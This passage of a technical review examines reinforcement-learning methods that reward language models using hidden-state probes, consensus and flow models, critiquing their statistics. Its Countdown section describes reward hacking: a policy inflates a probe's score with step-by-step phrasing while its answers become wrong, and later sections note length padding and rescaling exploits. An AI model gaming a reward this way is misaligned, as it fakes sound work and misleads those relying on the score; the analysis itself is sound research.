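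The probe also remained accurate after ordinary reinforcement learning. A probe fitted on the fine-tuned model had an AUROC of 0.953 on the verifier-trained model, compared with 0.982 for a probe refitted on the verifier-trained model. Selecting among 16 attempts with the refitted probe raised accuracy by 12.1 points, from 54.9% to 67.0%. With the older probe, the gain was only 1.8 points smaller. Sampling only until an attempt scored above 0.95 gave 67.5% accuracy with an average of 6.3 attempts. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained in the same way, the probe's AUROC was 0.974 and selection raised accuracy by 8.6 points.

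### Rewarding the score alone

Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's predicted probability at the end of the reasoning as the only reward. They did two runs of 100 updates, one starting from the verifier-trained model and one from the fine-tuned model. They logged the verifier's results but did not train on them.

| Update | Probe, verifier-trained start | Verifier, verifier-trained start | Probe, fine-tuned start | Verifier, fine-tuned start |
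|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

When training started from the verifier-trained model, the policy showed little change for about 30 updates. Then the probe's score climbed to 0.99 while the verifier's result dropped from 0.57 to 0.32. When training started from the fine-tuned model, the score rose and the verifier's result fell almost at once. The probe was trained on the verifier-trained model's traces, so the fine-tuned model's text was less like its training data, which may be why the policy exploited the probe sooner.

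The headline losses, 25 points for the policy that started from the verifier-trained model and 22 for the one that started from the fine-tuned model, use different measures. The 25-point loss comes from the training log, while the 22-point loss is the drop in first-answer accuracy on test problems, from 29.0% to 7.3%. On those test problems, the policy that started from the verifier-trained model lost 31 points in first-answer accuracy, falling from 55.0% to 23.6%.

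The logged values that the report calls accuracy may actually be the verifier's average reward, which counts a readable wrong answer as 0.1. If 7.3% of answers are correct and the rest are readable, the average reward is 0.073 + 0.1 × 0.927 ≈ 0.166, which matches the last logged value for the run that started from the fine-tuned model. The same calculation gives 0.312 for the other run, close to the logged 0.321. The test figures are therefore probably the better guide, and they show that both policies ended up less accurate than the fine-tuned model was before any reinforcement learning.

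### How the score rose

To find out what the policy had learned, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven markers of orderly reasoning in 8,000 rollouts from each of two models. The markers include "let me", "step by step", numbered steps and verification phrases such as "this works". The comparison covers only the policy that started from the fine-tuned model.

| | Verifier-trained model | After training on the probe's score |
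|---|---|---|
| Average number of markers, out of 7 | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| Rollouts with at least 3 markers | 15% | 100% |
| Wrong rollouts with at least 3 markers | 12.5% | 100% |
| Correlation between markers and correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |

In one rollout, this policy had to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68. It answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses every number once but equals 84. The verifier-trained model solved the problem with 97, 11 and 46. On that problem, this policy began "Let me analyze this step by step" and answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137.

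Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the probe had learned to associate an orderly style with correct answers, and that the policy produced the style without the arithmetic. This is plausible, but the marker counts don't prove it. The counts compare the trained policy with the verifier-trained model instead of the fine-tuned model that the policy started from, so the policy may have produced some of the markers before this training. The shares in the table also imply that about 17% of the verifier-trained model's correct rollouts had three or more markers, only slightly more than the 12.5% for its wrong rollouts. A direct test would be to add the markers to existing traces and measure whether the probe's score rises.

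The reward has a more basic flaw. The probe reads the hidden state before the policy writes its answer, so the score can't depend on the answer. Once the reasoning is fixed, every possible answer gets the same advantage A, and the average update from the answer's tokens is

Σ π(answer | reasoning) · A · ∇ log π(answer | reasoning) = A · ∇ Σ π(answer | reasoning) = A · ∇1 = 0

The sum runs over all possible answers, whose probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore doesn't reward the policy for answering in line with its reasoning. If changes to the reasoning damage the answers as a side effect, only the penalty for diverging from the original model can counteract this, and here that penalty was weak. The probe had learned to predict what the old policy would answer after such reasoning, but the reward did nothing to keep the policy answering that way. Placing the probe after the answer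 would fix this flaw but not the probe's other errors.

Repeating answers can't have earned the policy any reward, because the answers come after the position where the probe reads. This rules out the report's description of the policies as having found opposite tricks, with one giving many answers per rollout and the other giving one. According to the appendix, training also stopped every rollout after its first answer, and the repeated answers came from a mismatch in how the evaluation software recognised the end of a text.

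### Gradient access and the probe's direction

Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that, in general, a probe becomes less safe the more "gradient access" the policy has to it. They use this phrase to mean that the ordinary policy gradient pushes the policy towards high scores. No gradient passed through the probe itself, so the collapse happened with what Fel and colleagues call a detached score. Detaching a score therefore isn't enough to make it a safe reward for correctness.

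The report also calls the reader model frozen, but the software reloaded it from the latest checkpoint every round. The reader therefore changed with the policy, so changes in its hidden states, as well as changes in the text, may have raised the score. Scoring the final rollouts with the original model would have separated the two effects.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that training turned the probe's direction from a correlate of correctness into a cause of it. Before training on the score, steering along this direction changed accuracy by −7.2 to +2.1 percentage points relative to a random direction, depending on the strength. After the training run that started from the verifier-trained model, the difference at one strength was +8.3 points. They treat the earlier range as null results and place the new value outside it.

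With about 97 cases per condition, a difference of 8.3 points is only about 1.4 standard errors. The earlier range is the spread of three noisy estimates, not a confidence interval. Most of the difference comes from the random direction, which lowered accuracy from 23.7% to 17.0%. The probe's direction raised it only to 25.3%, a gain of one or two problems, and at double the strength it did worse than the random direction. A control with another direction that also correlates with correctness gave −1.5 points, but that estimate is just as noisy. So there is little evidence that the probe's direction became causal.

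The collapse is much too large for sampling error in the test to explain. But Yeung and Ramaswamy report only one run from each starting model, with one algorithm, on one task, and at 0.5 billion parameters. They repeated the probe's accuracy and selection tests at 1.5 billion parameters, but did not repeat the training on its score.

### Two hybrids with the verifier

The same project includes two designs that keep the verifier in the reward. Both started from the fine-tuned model, ran for 100 updates, and avoided the collapse.

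One method multiplies the probe's score by the verifier's result, so a wrong answer gets a reward of at most 0.1. After training with this method, the model's first answers were right 61.1% of the time on 500 problems, compared with 58.3% after training on the verifier alone. The difference is about 0.9 standard errors with one attempt per problem. It is 3.6 standard errors if all 8,000 rollouts are counted as independent, but the 16 attempts at each problem are not independent.

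Multiplying by the probe score still gives the model an incentive to raise that score. A wrong answer with a probe score of 1 earns 0.1, more than the 0.05 earned by a correct answer with a score of 0.05. Such cases should be rare when the probe is this accurate, but among correct answers the reward always favours whichever style the probe scores higher.

In the other design, the policy makes eight attempts at each problem. The update uses only the four with the highest probe scores, and their rewards come from the verifier. First answers were right 59.8% of the time, but the gain is again too small to be sure of. The average number of answers per rollout fell from 1.83 to 0.91, which Yeung and Ramaswamy describe as learning to commit early and get it right. However, an average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of rollouts contained no answer. Training rollouts also stopped after one answer,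 so the probe can't have selected against repeated answers, and the cause of this large drop is unclear. Yeung and Ramaswamy also propose using the probe only to reduce noise in the update, but they did not run that version.

### Latent-GRPO

*Silence the Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, January 2026) reports the opposite result for a reward that needs neither a verifier nor a trained probe. Its method, Latent-GRPO, rewards each attempt at a problem for having a final hidden state close to those of the other attempts. The method builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Latent-GRPO computes the rewards as follows.

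1. The policy makes eight attempts at a problem. From each, the algorithm takes the last layer's hidden state at the final token and scales it to length 1.
2. The average of the eight vectors, also scaled to length 1, is the first estimate of the centre.
3. Each attempt gets a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is its distance from the centre and σ is the standard deviation of the eight distances. Distant attempts therefore count for little.
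4. The weighted average becomes the new centre. The algorithm repeats the weighting up to five times.
5. The closest attempt gets a reward of 1 and the farthest gets 0, with the others in between according to their distance.

The paper calls these rewards dense because they vary continuously, but each trace still gets only one.

The last step also creates differences in reward that may not be useful. Wolf and colleagues measured how much their probe's reward varied before they trained on it, because the policy would learn nothing from nearly equal scores. Latent-GRPO instead stretches any variation to the full range. If all eight attempts are correct, every one gets an advantage of zero with a verifier, but Latent-GRPO still rewards some and penalises others.

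Correct attempts may be closer to the centre because they end in the same answer, while wrong ones often end in different answers. To check, Zhang, Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 attempts at one GSM8K problem and labelled them with GPT-4o. The 913 correct attempts averaged a distance of 0.249 from the centre, and the 34 wrong ones averaged 1.029. However, the correct attempts made up 91% of the sample, so they largely determined the centre. In groups of eight, the attempt closest to the centre matched the external judge's choice about 85% of the time. On a problem like this one, an attempt picked at random would be correct 91% of the time.

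Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured a cosine similarity of about 0.84 between the hidden states of correct rollouts just before the answer. They attribute this to the rollouts having to produce the same answer. Latent-GRPO uses the hidden state at the end of the rollout, after the answer. Its reward may therefore be close to a vote for the most common answer, and such a vote is much simpler to compute from the text. Zhang, Ma and colleagues don't compare their reward with a vote.

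### When most attempts are wrong

The algorithm doesn't use correctness, so it gives high rewards to attempts that cluster together whether they are right or wrong. For example, if six of eight attempts are wrong and cluster together, while the two correct ones lie elsewhere, the wrong ones get the high rewards.

A majority of wrong attempts is less of a problem if their answers differ. Suppose the two correct attempts have identical hidden states, while the six wrong ones are at right angles to them and to each other. The first centre has a cosine similarity of 2/√10 = 0.63 with the correct attempts and 1/√10 = 0.32 with each wrong one. The weights magnify this difference, so the centre moves toward the correct pair, which gets the highest reward. But if three of the wrong attempts share an answer and a hidden state, the centre moves toward those three instead. Real hidden states don't separate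 this cleanly, but the algorithm tends to reward the largest tight cluster, whether it is right or wrong.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues state that the weighting keeps training stable even when the initial samples are poor, but they report no test on groups that are mostly wrong. The corresponding failure in training on majority votes is that the model's consistent errors become labels, which *CoVerRL* (2026) calls the "consensus trap". It also trains the model as a verifier to filter out these errors, and reports results 4.7 to 5.9% better than methods without labels. However, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that training on incorrect majority votes can still improve reasoning. A wrong majority on one problem therefore need not ruin a training run, even though the reward on that problem favors wrong answers.

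### How strong the reported gains are

The table gives percent accuracy after training with rewards from a GPT-4o judge, a rule that checks the answer, or Latent-GRPO.

| Dataset and model | GPT-4o | Rule | Latent-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | 53.5 | 58.4 | 61.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B | 64.2 | 71.6 | 73.9 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 72.1 | 79.9 | 82.3 |
| MATH, Qwen3-0.6B | 52.9 | 55.6 | 58.5 |
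| MATH, Qwen3-1.7B | 65.8 | 42.1 | 78.5 |
| MATH, Qwen3-4B | 77.4 | 62.6 | 77.5 |

Latent-GRPO leads in every row. On GSM8K, it beats the rule-based reward by 2.3 to 2.8 points. With 1,000 test problems, that is 1.2 to 1.4 standard errors for each model, so each result is weak evidence alone, but their agreement adds some support. The very large leads on MATH are harder to believe. When trained with the rule-based reward, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did much worse than the 0.6-billion-parameter one, which suggests a fault in that baseline, such as a rule that rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form.

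The comparison also leaves out the untrained models, so it doesn't show whether Latent-GRPO improved them. They are included in a separate experiment that used a mixture of datasets for training. On MATH-500, Qwen3-0.6B dropped from 77.6% to 67.3%. Qwen3-1.7B lost accuracy on all three mathematics benchmarks, while Qwen3-4B gained 0.5 to 1.1 points on each. The clearest gains were outside mathematics. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 54.5% to 68.7%, but training with GPT-4o as the judge raised it almost as much, to 67.4%.

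The untrained models' MATH-500 scores (77.6%, 93.4% and 97.0%) are also far above the trained models' scores in the MATH rows of the table. The test problems differ, and the settings may too. Still, a model that scores well below its ability can improve just by finishing its answers or writing them in the expected format.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trains checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 on random rewards and finds that the change in accuracy depends on the checkpoint. Zhang, Ma and colleagues report no run with random rewards, so some of their gains might have appeared with any reward. But in their comparison on GSM8K, finding the centre by repeated weighting did 4.1 to 5.4 points better than using a plain average, which is some evidence that the details of the reward matter.

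Training with the hidden-state reward took about half as long as training with GPT-4o, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues limited to two requests per second. It took about as long as training with the rule.

### Movement between layers as a reward

Hajrullahu (2025), in *Learning from Within*, a master's thesis at LMU Munich, tried a reward that also needs no labels but doesn't compare attempts with each other. It measures how much the hidden state changes from layer to layer. Let H(ℓ) be the average hidden state of the response's tokens at layer ℓ. The score adds two quantities:

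movement = average length of H(ℓ+1) − H(ℓ)

curvature = average length of H(ℓ+1) − 2H(ℓ) + H(ℓ−1)

The method divides both by the distance between the first and last layers' averages. A response therefore scores higher when its hidden states take a long, winding path through the layers than when they take a direct one. The highest-scoring attempt at each problem gets a reward of 1, and the lowest-scoring gets 0.

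Hajrullahu first computed this score while training Qwen2.5 models on correctness, without using it in the training. Over 4,096 rollouts, the score's AUROC for correctness was 0.72 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.62 for the 3-billion and 0.78 for the 7-billion. These figures pool rollouts from 512 problems, so the score may partly reflect how hard each problem is rather than whether a given rollout is correct.

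He then trained with the score as the only reward. The score rose steadily, but results on Math12k, a collection of competition problems, collapsed. The GSM8K results in the table use a lenient check that accepts any extractable number.

| Model | Math12k, before | Math12k, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 3B | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
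| 7B | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The Math12k check counts only answers inside a box command, and the reward did not encourage the models to keep using one. Since the 7B model could still solve 76% of the GSM8K problems, much of its drop on Math12k probably came from losing the answer format. Its result on GSM8K with a strict check rose from 0.37 to 0.63. The 3B model's drop on the lenient check is harder to explain that way. Training on the score did not improve any model's Math12k result, whereas training on correctness and format raised the results to between 0.60 and 0.80.

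The score also stopped predicting correctness. After 23 updates of training on it, AUROC was 0.51, 0.49 and 0.59, from the smallest model to the largest. The last figure, for the 7B model, comes from the thesis's table; the text gives 0.81. The table also lists a PR-AUC of 0.09 for that model, about what random scores would give if 9% of rollouts counted as correct. Such a low rate would fit a model that had mostly stopped boxing its answers. Hajrullahu stopped training the two smaller models after 55 and 115 updates, and completed all 345 for the largest.

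### Why the results disagree

The three experiments differ in so many ways that no single cause stands out.

| | Countdown probe | Latent-GRPO | Layer movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Fixed probe | Centre recomputed for each group | Fixed formula |
| Position read | Before the answer | Final token | Average over the response |
| Model | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen3, 0.6B to 4B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 7B |
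| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Weight of the penalty for divergence | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The most interesting difference is the target. A fixed probe or formula gives the policy a fixed score to maximise. If one rollout in a hundred has a style that the probe overrates, it gets a high reward and the style spreads. Under Latent-GRPO, the same rollout would probably be far from the group's centre and get a low reward, so a target that depends on the group is hard to exploit with rare text. But it doesn't protect against errors that are already common, and it penalises a correct solution that only one attempt in eight finds. Rescaling rewards within the group can't explain the protection, because Hajrullahu did that too.

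Recomputing the centre also makes drift in the hidden states matter less, because all eight states come from the same version of the policy. The Countdown probe's weights stayed fixed while the model supplying its hidden states changed. But the probe had lost little accuracy over 100 updates of verifier training, so drift alone is unlikely to explain that collapse.

Run length only partly explains the different results. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that training on rewards from the model itself succeeds early and collapses later, and that small datasets prevent the collapse. The Countdown run from the verifier-trained model fits the first finding, since it looked harmless for 30 updates. However, Zhang, Ma and colleagues went through 2,000 GSM8K problems twice, one problem at a time, at the same learning rate as the Countdown study, which was long enough for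 a quick collapse to appear. Their small training set may have helped prevent one, and a longer run could still end differently.

The penalty for diverging from the original model may matter more, because keeping the policy close to a competent model limits how much it can exploit the reward. The penalty's weight was 100 times greater in Latent-GRPO than in the Countdown study. The weights aren't exactly comparable because the rewards have different scales, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the advantages only a few times larger, which doesn't offset the difference in weight. Neither study varied the weight.

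GSM8K also suits Latent-GRPO better than Countdown does, because each problem has one numerical answer and correct attempts therefore end alike. A Countdown problem can have several correct expressions, so correct attempts might form several clusters. Starting accuracy matters too, since consensus is useful mainly when the model reaches the right answer more often than any single wrong one. Low starting accuracy can't be the full explanation, though, because Hajrullahu's 7B model solved 73% of its test problems before training and still collapsed.

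Finally, a reward for consensus may need a strong starting model because it mostly reinforces what the model already does. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* describes such rewards as sharpening the model's initial distribution. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 60% of the time, sharpening can raise that to nearly 100%. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, sharpening lowers its accuracy towards zero. The Qwen3 models had already been trained extensively in mathematics, so the first case was probably more common.

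Even if Latent-GRPO's gains hold up, it would be hard to turn the method into a step reward. It works because different attempts at a problem end at a comparable point, where their answers either match or don't. But the fourth step of one attempt has no obvious counterpart in another, which may solve the problem differently or divide the same solution into different steps. A correct but unusual step would be an outlier, so it would be scored as a mistake.

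## Training with hidden-state signals beside a verifier

When a verifier checks every final answer, hidden states can play a smaller part in training. They can help reduce noise in the updates, which leaves the goal of training unchanged. They can also shift credit between parts of an attempt, which can distort that goal, or supply an extra reward or loss, which adds another goal.

### A probe as the baseline

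Training subtracts the group's average reward from each reward as a baseline, and this average is noisy when the group has few attempts. If the policy solves a problem 75% of the time, a good baseline is 0.75, but RLOO with two attempts uses the other attempt's reward, which is either 0 or 1. This doubles the variance of the advantage, from 0.19 to 0.38.

Making more attempts at each problem improves the average but leaves room for fewer problems in a batch. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, show what this costs. For a batch of B attempts, with m at each problem, the variance of the update is

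(W + m·P) / B

where W is the variance between attempts at the same problem and P is the variance between problems. With 512 attempts, moving from eight attempts at each of 64 problems to two at each of 256 cuts the P term to a quarter. The formula assumes that the baseline is equally good in both cases, so the gain depends on getting a good baseline from somewhere other than a large group.

Their method, POISE (Policy Optimization with Internal State Value Estimation), gets it from a linear probe.

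1. The policy makes two attempts at each problem, and the verifier gives each attempt 1 or 0.
2. For each attempt, the algorithm averages one layer's hidden states over the last few tokens of the problem and over the last few tokens of the reasoning. It adds three measures of the entropy of the model's next-token predictions.
3. From the features of attempt 1, the probe predicts the baseline for attempt 2, and from those of attempt 2 the baseline for attempt 1.
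4. The algorithm then refits the probe on recent attempts. The target for each attempt is the other attempt's reward.

Suppose attempt 1 is correct and attempt 2 is wrong, and the probe predicts 0.8 from attempt 1 and 0.7 from attempt 2. The advantage is then 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 for attempt 1 and 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 for attempt 2.

The probe is trained on the other attempt's reward, so it learns to predict how likely the policy is to solve the problem, not whether the attempt it reads is correct. Problem difficulty made many correctness probes look better than they were, but this probe is supposed to detect it.

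### Why the baseline leaves the goal unchanged

Take one problem x and a baseline b that doesn't depend on the attempt y. Its average contribution to the update is zero, just as in the Countdown study, where every possible answer after the same reasoning got the same advantage:

Σ π(y | x) · b · ∇ log π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0

Even a very inaccurate baseline therefore affects only the noise in the updates, not their average. POISE meets the condition because the policy samples the two attempts independently and the algorithm computes their baselines before refitting the probe on those attempts. An attempt can't influence its own baseline, so training doesn't reward the policy for writing text that the probe scores incorrectly.

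If the probe instead read the attempt being graded, b would depend on y and the sum would no longer be zero. The average update would then push the policy to increase R(y) − b(y), which it could do by answering correctly or by making the probe predict failure. An accurate probe would also leave the policy almost nothing to learn from. If it gave correct attempts 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, the advantages would shrink to +0.1 and −0.1.

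The proof applies only approximately to POISE. POISE's update clips large changes, as many current algorithms do, and divides each attempt's contribution by the attempt's length. Length depends on y, so the baseline terms no longer cancel exactly.

### The value head in actor-critic training

Reinforcement learning has long used learned baselines. In actor-critic methods, a second model, the critic, predicts the reward still to come for the policy, or actor. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method of this kind for language models, usually gives the critic a full language-model backbone. A value head, which is a linear layer on top of the backbone, converts a hidden state into a predicted reward. According to Choi and colleagues, training such a critic roughly doubles memory use and the computation needed for optimisation.

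The probe in POISE is essentially a value head attached to the policy, except that its training error never changes the policy's weights. It uses hidden states that the policy already computes for its own update. For Qwen3-4B, the probe has 5,123 inputs, and refitting it is a linear regression.

POISE gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, whereas a PPO critic predicts a value for every prefix, so each token can have its own. In the PPO runs that Choi and colleagues used for comparison, a token's advantage was the final reward minus the critic's value for the text before it. That text is fixed before the model chooses the token, so the baseline argument still holds. A probe could similarly give each step its own advantage if it read the hidden state just before the step. This would assign the same credit as potential-based shaping does when there is a verifier. Choi and colleagues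 leave finer credit assignment to future work.

### How accurate and useful the baseline is

Choi and colleagues first tested the probe on recorded attempts by four models (1.5 to 120 billion parameters) on five datasets covering mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following. They compared its predictions with the success rate over eight attempts. The probe's average error was smaller than that of a critic as large as the policy in 16 of 20 cases, and its correlation was higher in 18. For Qwen3-4B on one mathematics set, the probe's correlation was 0.87 and the critic's was 0.68.

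The comparison gives the probe two advantages. The probe was given a finished attempt as well as the problem, while this critic was given only the problem. Both were trained on 4,096 examples, which is plenty for a linear regression but few for fine-tuning a whole language model.

The main training runs used problems from six domains, including mathematics, code and logic. The table gives average scores on 17 benchmarks. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO that skips problems on which all attempts succeed or all fail.

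| Method | Attempts per problem | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| PPO | 1 | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

POISE has the best average for both models, but its lead over PPO is less than a point, and the averages have no error estimates. The saving in computation is a stronger argument for POISE than the difference in accuracy. RLOO with two attempts per problem does about as well as DAPO with eight, which supports the point about covering more problems.

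A smaller experiment with Qwen3-4B on mathematics alone compared versions of the probe. Scores are averages over seven competition benchmarks.

| Version | Attempts per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 25.8 |
| Baseline from the attempt's own features | 1 | 40.7 |
| Entropy measures only | 2 | 46.3 |
| Hidden states of the problem only | 1 | 47.5 |
| Hidden states of the reasoning only | 2 | 48.7 |
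| PPO | 1 | 49.3 |
| POISE | 2 | 50.1 |

Performance fell by more than nine points when the probe could read the attempt it helped to grade. That version had only one attempt per problem, so the probe was presumably also trained on that attempt's own reward, which would make the bias worse. Three entropy numbers alone provided most of the gain, so hidden states improve this baseline but are not essential to it.

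Choi and colleagues checked the probe against eight new attempts per problem every 40 updates during the main run on Qwen3-4B, and it stayed about equally accurate throughout. This is encouraging evidence about probe drift, but the algorithm refitted the probe at every update with new results from the verifier, so these checks don't show that a fixed probe would have stayed accurate.

### Weighting credit by distance

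*Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden states to decide which parts of an attempt deserve more credit or blame. Its method, SHEAR (Span-level Hidden state Enabled Advantage Reweighting), compares correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem without a probe and gives more weight to passages where their hidden states differ.

The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which treats a passage as a cloud of points, one for each hidden state, and measures the smallest average movement that turns one cloud into another. In one dimension, the clouds {0, 2} and {1, 1} have the same mean, but their distance is 1 because each point has to move by 1. The measure can therefore detect differences in spread that comparing averages would miss.

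SHEAR computes its weights in four steps:

1. It cuts each attempt into overlapping spans of 100 tokens, with a new span starting every 25 tokens, and takes the last layer's hidden states.
2. For each span in a correct attempt, it finds the nearest span in any incorrect attempt, and the reverse for spans in incorrect attempts.
3. It divides these distances by the average length of the hidden-state vectors in the group.
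4. Each token gets the largest distance among the spans that contain it, and the algorithm multiplies the token's advantage by this weight.

In the pencil problem, the correct attempt begins with "12 × 15 = 170". If several failed attempts contain the same line, its hidden states should have a close match among them, so the line gets a low weight and training reinforces it less. A correct multiplication in a failed attempt resembles passages from successful attempts, so training penalises it less. (Real spans are longer than these lines.)

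This comes close to a step reward learned from outcome labels alone, but a weight can't change the sign of an advantage, so training still reinforces "170" whenever the attempt succeeds.

Positive weights can nevertheless change which steps training favours, so SHEAR lacks the guarantee that POISE has. Suppose a step leads to success half the time, while the policy's average success rate on the problem is 0.4. Without weights, the step's average credit is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.1, so training correctly favours it. If the step's weight is 0.6 in successful attempts and 1 in failed ones, its average credit becomes 0.5 × 0.36 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.02, so training wrongly discourages it.

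### Whether the distance follows errors

To test the idea, Chen and colleagues sampled eight attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B at each MATH-500 problem and kept the 84% of problems that had both correct and incorrect attempts. They cut the attempts at regular positions and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. They then compared the share of continuations that ended correctly with the distance of the span before the cut.

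When averaged by position, success fell along the trace while distance rose, with a correlation of −0.96. Much of this may reflect which attempts are still running at late positions. The value of a prefix is the average of the values it can have one step later, so the average value over all of a policy's attempts should not systematically rise or fall. But if wrong attempts tend to run longer, they make up more of the sample at late positions, and average success falls without any particular step causing it.

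Changes within a trace are better evidence. Where the success rate changed from one cut to the next, the change correlated at −0.42 with the change in distance. The threshold of 1/16, which Chen and colleagues describe as a filter for meaningful changes, removes only cases with no change, because with 16 continuations every nonzero change is at least 1/16. Two estimates from the same prefix would often differ by more than that. Such noise normally weakens a correlation, so −0.42 still suggests a real link between success and distance.

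The correlation between distance and success was much weaker at a fixed position, ranging from −0.055 early in the trace to −0.225 late, so position accounts for much of the association. Subhnil and colleagues found that a rule based only on length located failing steps as well as a trained probe did. A natural control would therefore be a weight that depends only on position and rises along the trace. The ablations for SHEAR compare different distances but don't include this control.

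Larger distances were associated with lower success in correct attempts as well as incorrect ones. In a correct attempt, SHEAR may therefore give the most credit to passages from which the policy was more likely to fail. These could be difficult steps that the policy handled well, or poor steps that it later corrected.

A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which spans after an error have larger expected distances than spans before it. It compares a span after the error with the corresponding span of a correct attempt. The distance between the distributions that generate their hidden states must exceed

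4CM · n^(−1/d)

where M is the maximum length of a hidden-state vector, C is a constant, n is the number of tokens in a span and d is the number of entries in a hidden state. With n = 100 and d = 4,096, the last factor is 0.999, so having a hundred tokens hardly lowers the bar. No two clouds can be more than 2M apart, so the condition can hold only if C is below about 0.5. The theorem would be more informative if hidden states varied in only a few directions, but it doesn't assume this.

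### What SHEAR gains

Chen and colleagues trained three models on mathematics with each method, using three random seeds. The table gives the average over five competition benchmarks. "Entropy" changes the advantages according to the entropy of the model's predictions. The last two columns use Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the process reward model from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. One uses it to weight the advantages, and the other uses it with the lowest-score rule from *Stop Summation*.

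| Model | GRPO | SHEAR | Entropy | Process reward model, weights | Process reward model, lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 51.2 | 49.5 | 49.6 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.7 | 26.2 | 25.1 | 25.1 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.4 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 41.2 | 37.4 |

SHEAR beats GRPO by about 1.5 points on each model. However, SHEAR's five printed scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B average 50.9, not the reported 51.2, which would reduce the gain on that model to 1.2 points. On code, the gains are 0.6 to 1.1 points.

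For every run, Chen and colleagues report the checkpoint with the highest average score on the test benchmarks. All methods had this advantage, but choosing checkpoints this way raises the scores and makes small differences less certain. The gains are still consistent enough to suggest a modest real effect.

The process reward model gave weak results on Qwen2.5-14B even though it was trained on labels for individual steps, which SHEAR doesn't need. Chen and colleagues blame a growing mismatch between the fixed reward model and the changing policy. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the reward model's accuracy during policy training.

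Two other distances between clouds of hidden states worked almost as well as the Wasserstein distance. Using only the angle between the spans' average hidden states did slightly worse than GRPO, peaking at 48.4 compared with 48.8. Giving every attempt the same average weight kept most of SHEAR's gain, so the benefit comes mainly from moving credit within attempts. SHEAR's calculations added 7% to 16% to training time.

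The only check for gaming was whether the training curves collapsed, and they did not. A wrong attempt can reduce its penalty by producing hidden states like those of correct attempts, but it can't earn a positive advantage. Chen and colleagues tested the link between hidden-state distance and success only on the initial model, so the distance may mean something different later in training.

### A reward for familiar hidden states

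Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RLFR*, add a reward for every token. The reward is high when the token's hidden state resembles those from a reference collection of good solutions. The collection is initially drawn from existing solutions to 93,000 mathematics problems, and the algorithm keeps updating it during training with the policy's own correct attempts.

A flow model measures the resemblance. This is a small network that learns how to turn random noise into hidden states from the collection. Training mixes a reference hidden state h with noise ε,

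h(t) = (1 − t) · ε + t · h

and the network sees the mixture and t, and has to predict the direction h − ε. The squared error of this prediction is the deviation. It is usually small for hidden states like those in the collection and larger for unfamiliar ones. The flow model is a trained network that reads hidden states, but unlike a correctness probe it never learns from wrong attempts.

RLFR rescales the deviations within each attempt to run from −1 to 1 and ignores values between −0.6 and 0.6. It multiplies the rest by −0.01, which gives flow rewards of up to +0.01 for familiar tokens and down to −0.01 for unfamiliar ones. A token's advantage is the verifier's advantage plus the flow rewards of that token and all later ones.

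These small rewards can add up to outweigh the verifier. Each nonzero reward is between 0.006 and 0.01 in size, so 100 to 167 more rewarded tokens than penalised ones add 1 to the advantage of earlier tokens. That cancels the advantage of −1 that a wrong answer gets when half the attempts in its group are correct. A bonus that was the same for every attempt would do no harm on average, but one that grows with length favours longer attempts. The flow rewards are not differences of potentials, so they lack the protection against padding that potential-based shaping would give.

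A policy may also be able to exploit the rescaling. One extremely unfamiliar token would receive a penalty of 0.01, but it would push all the others towards the familiar end of the scale and raise many of their rewards. Tracking the total flow reward alongside length and correctness during training would show whether a policy exploits either weakness.

The rewarded tokens suggest that the signal partly reflects style. Early in training, it rewarded mathematical notation such as "frac", "sqrt" and "theta" and penalised words such as "problem", "need" and "determine". Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a preference for carrying out the solution over empty connecting text, but a policy can write more notation without reasoning better. The reward also depends on context, since the same token could be rewarded in one place and penalised in another.

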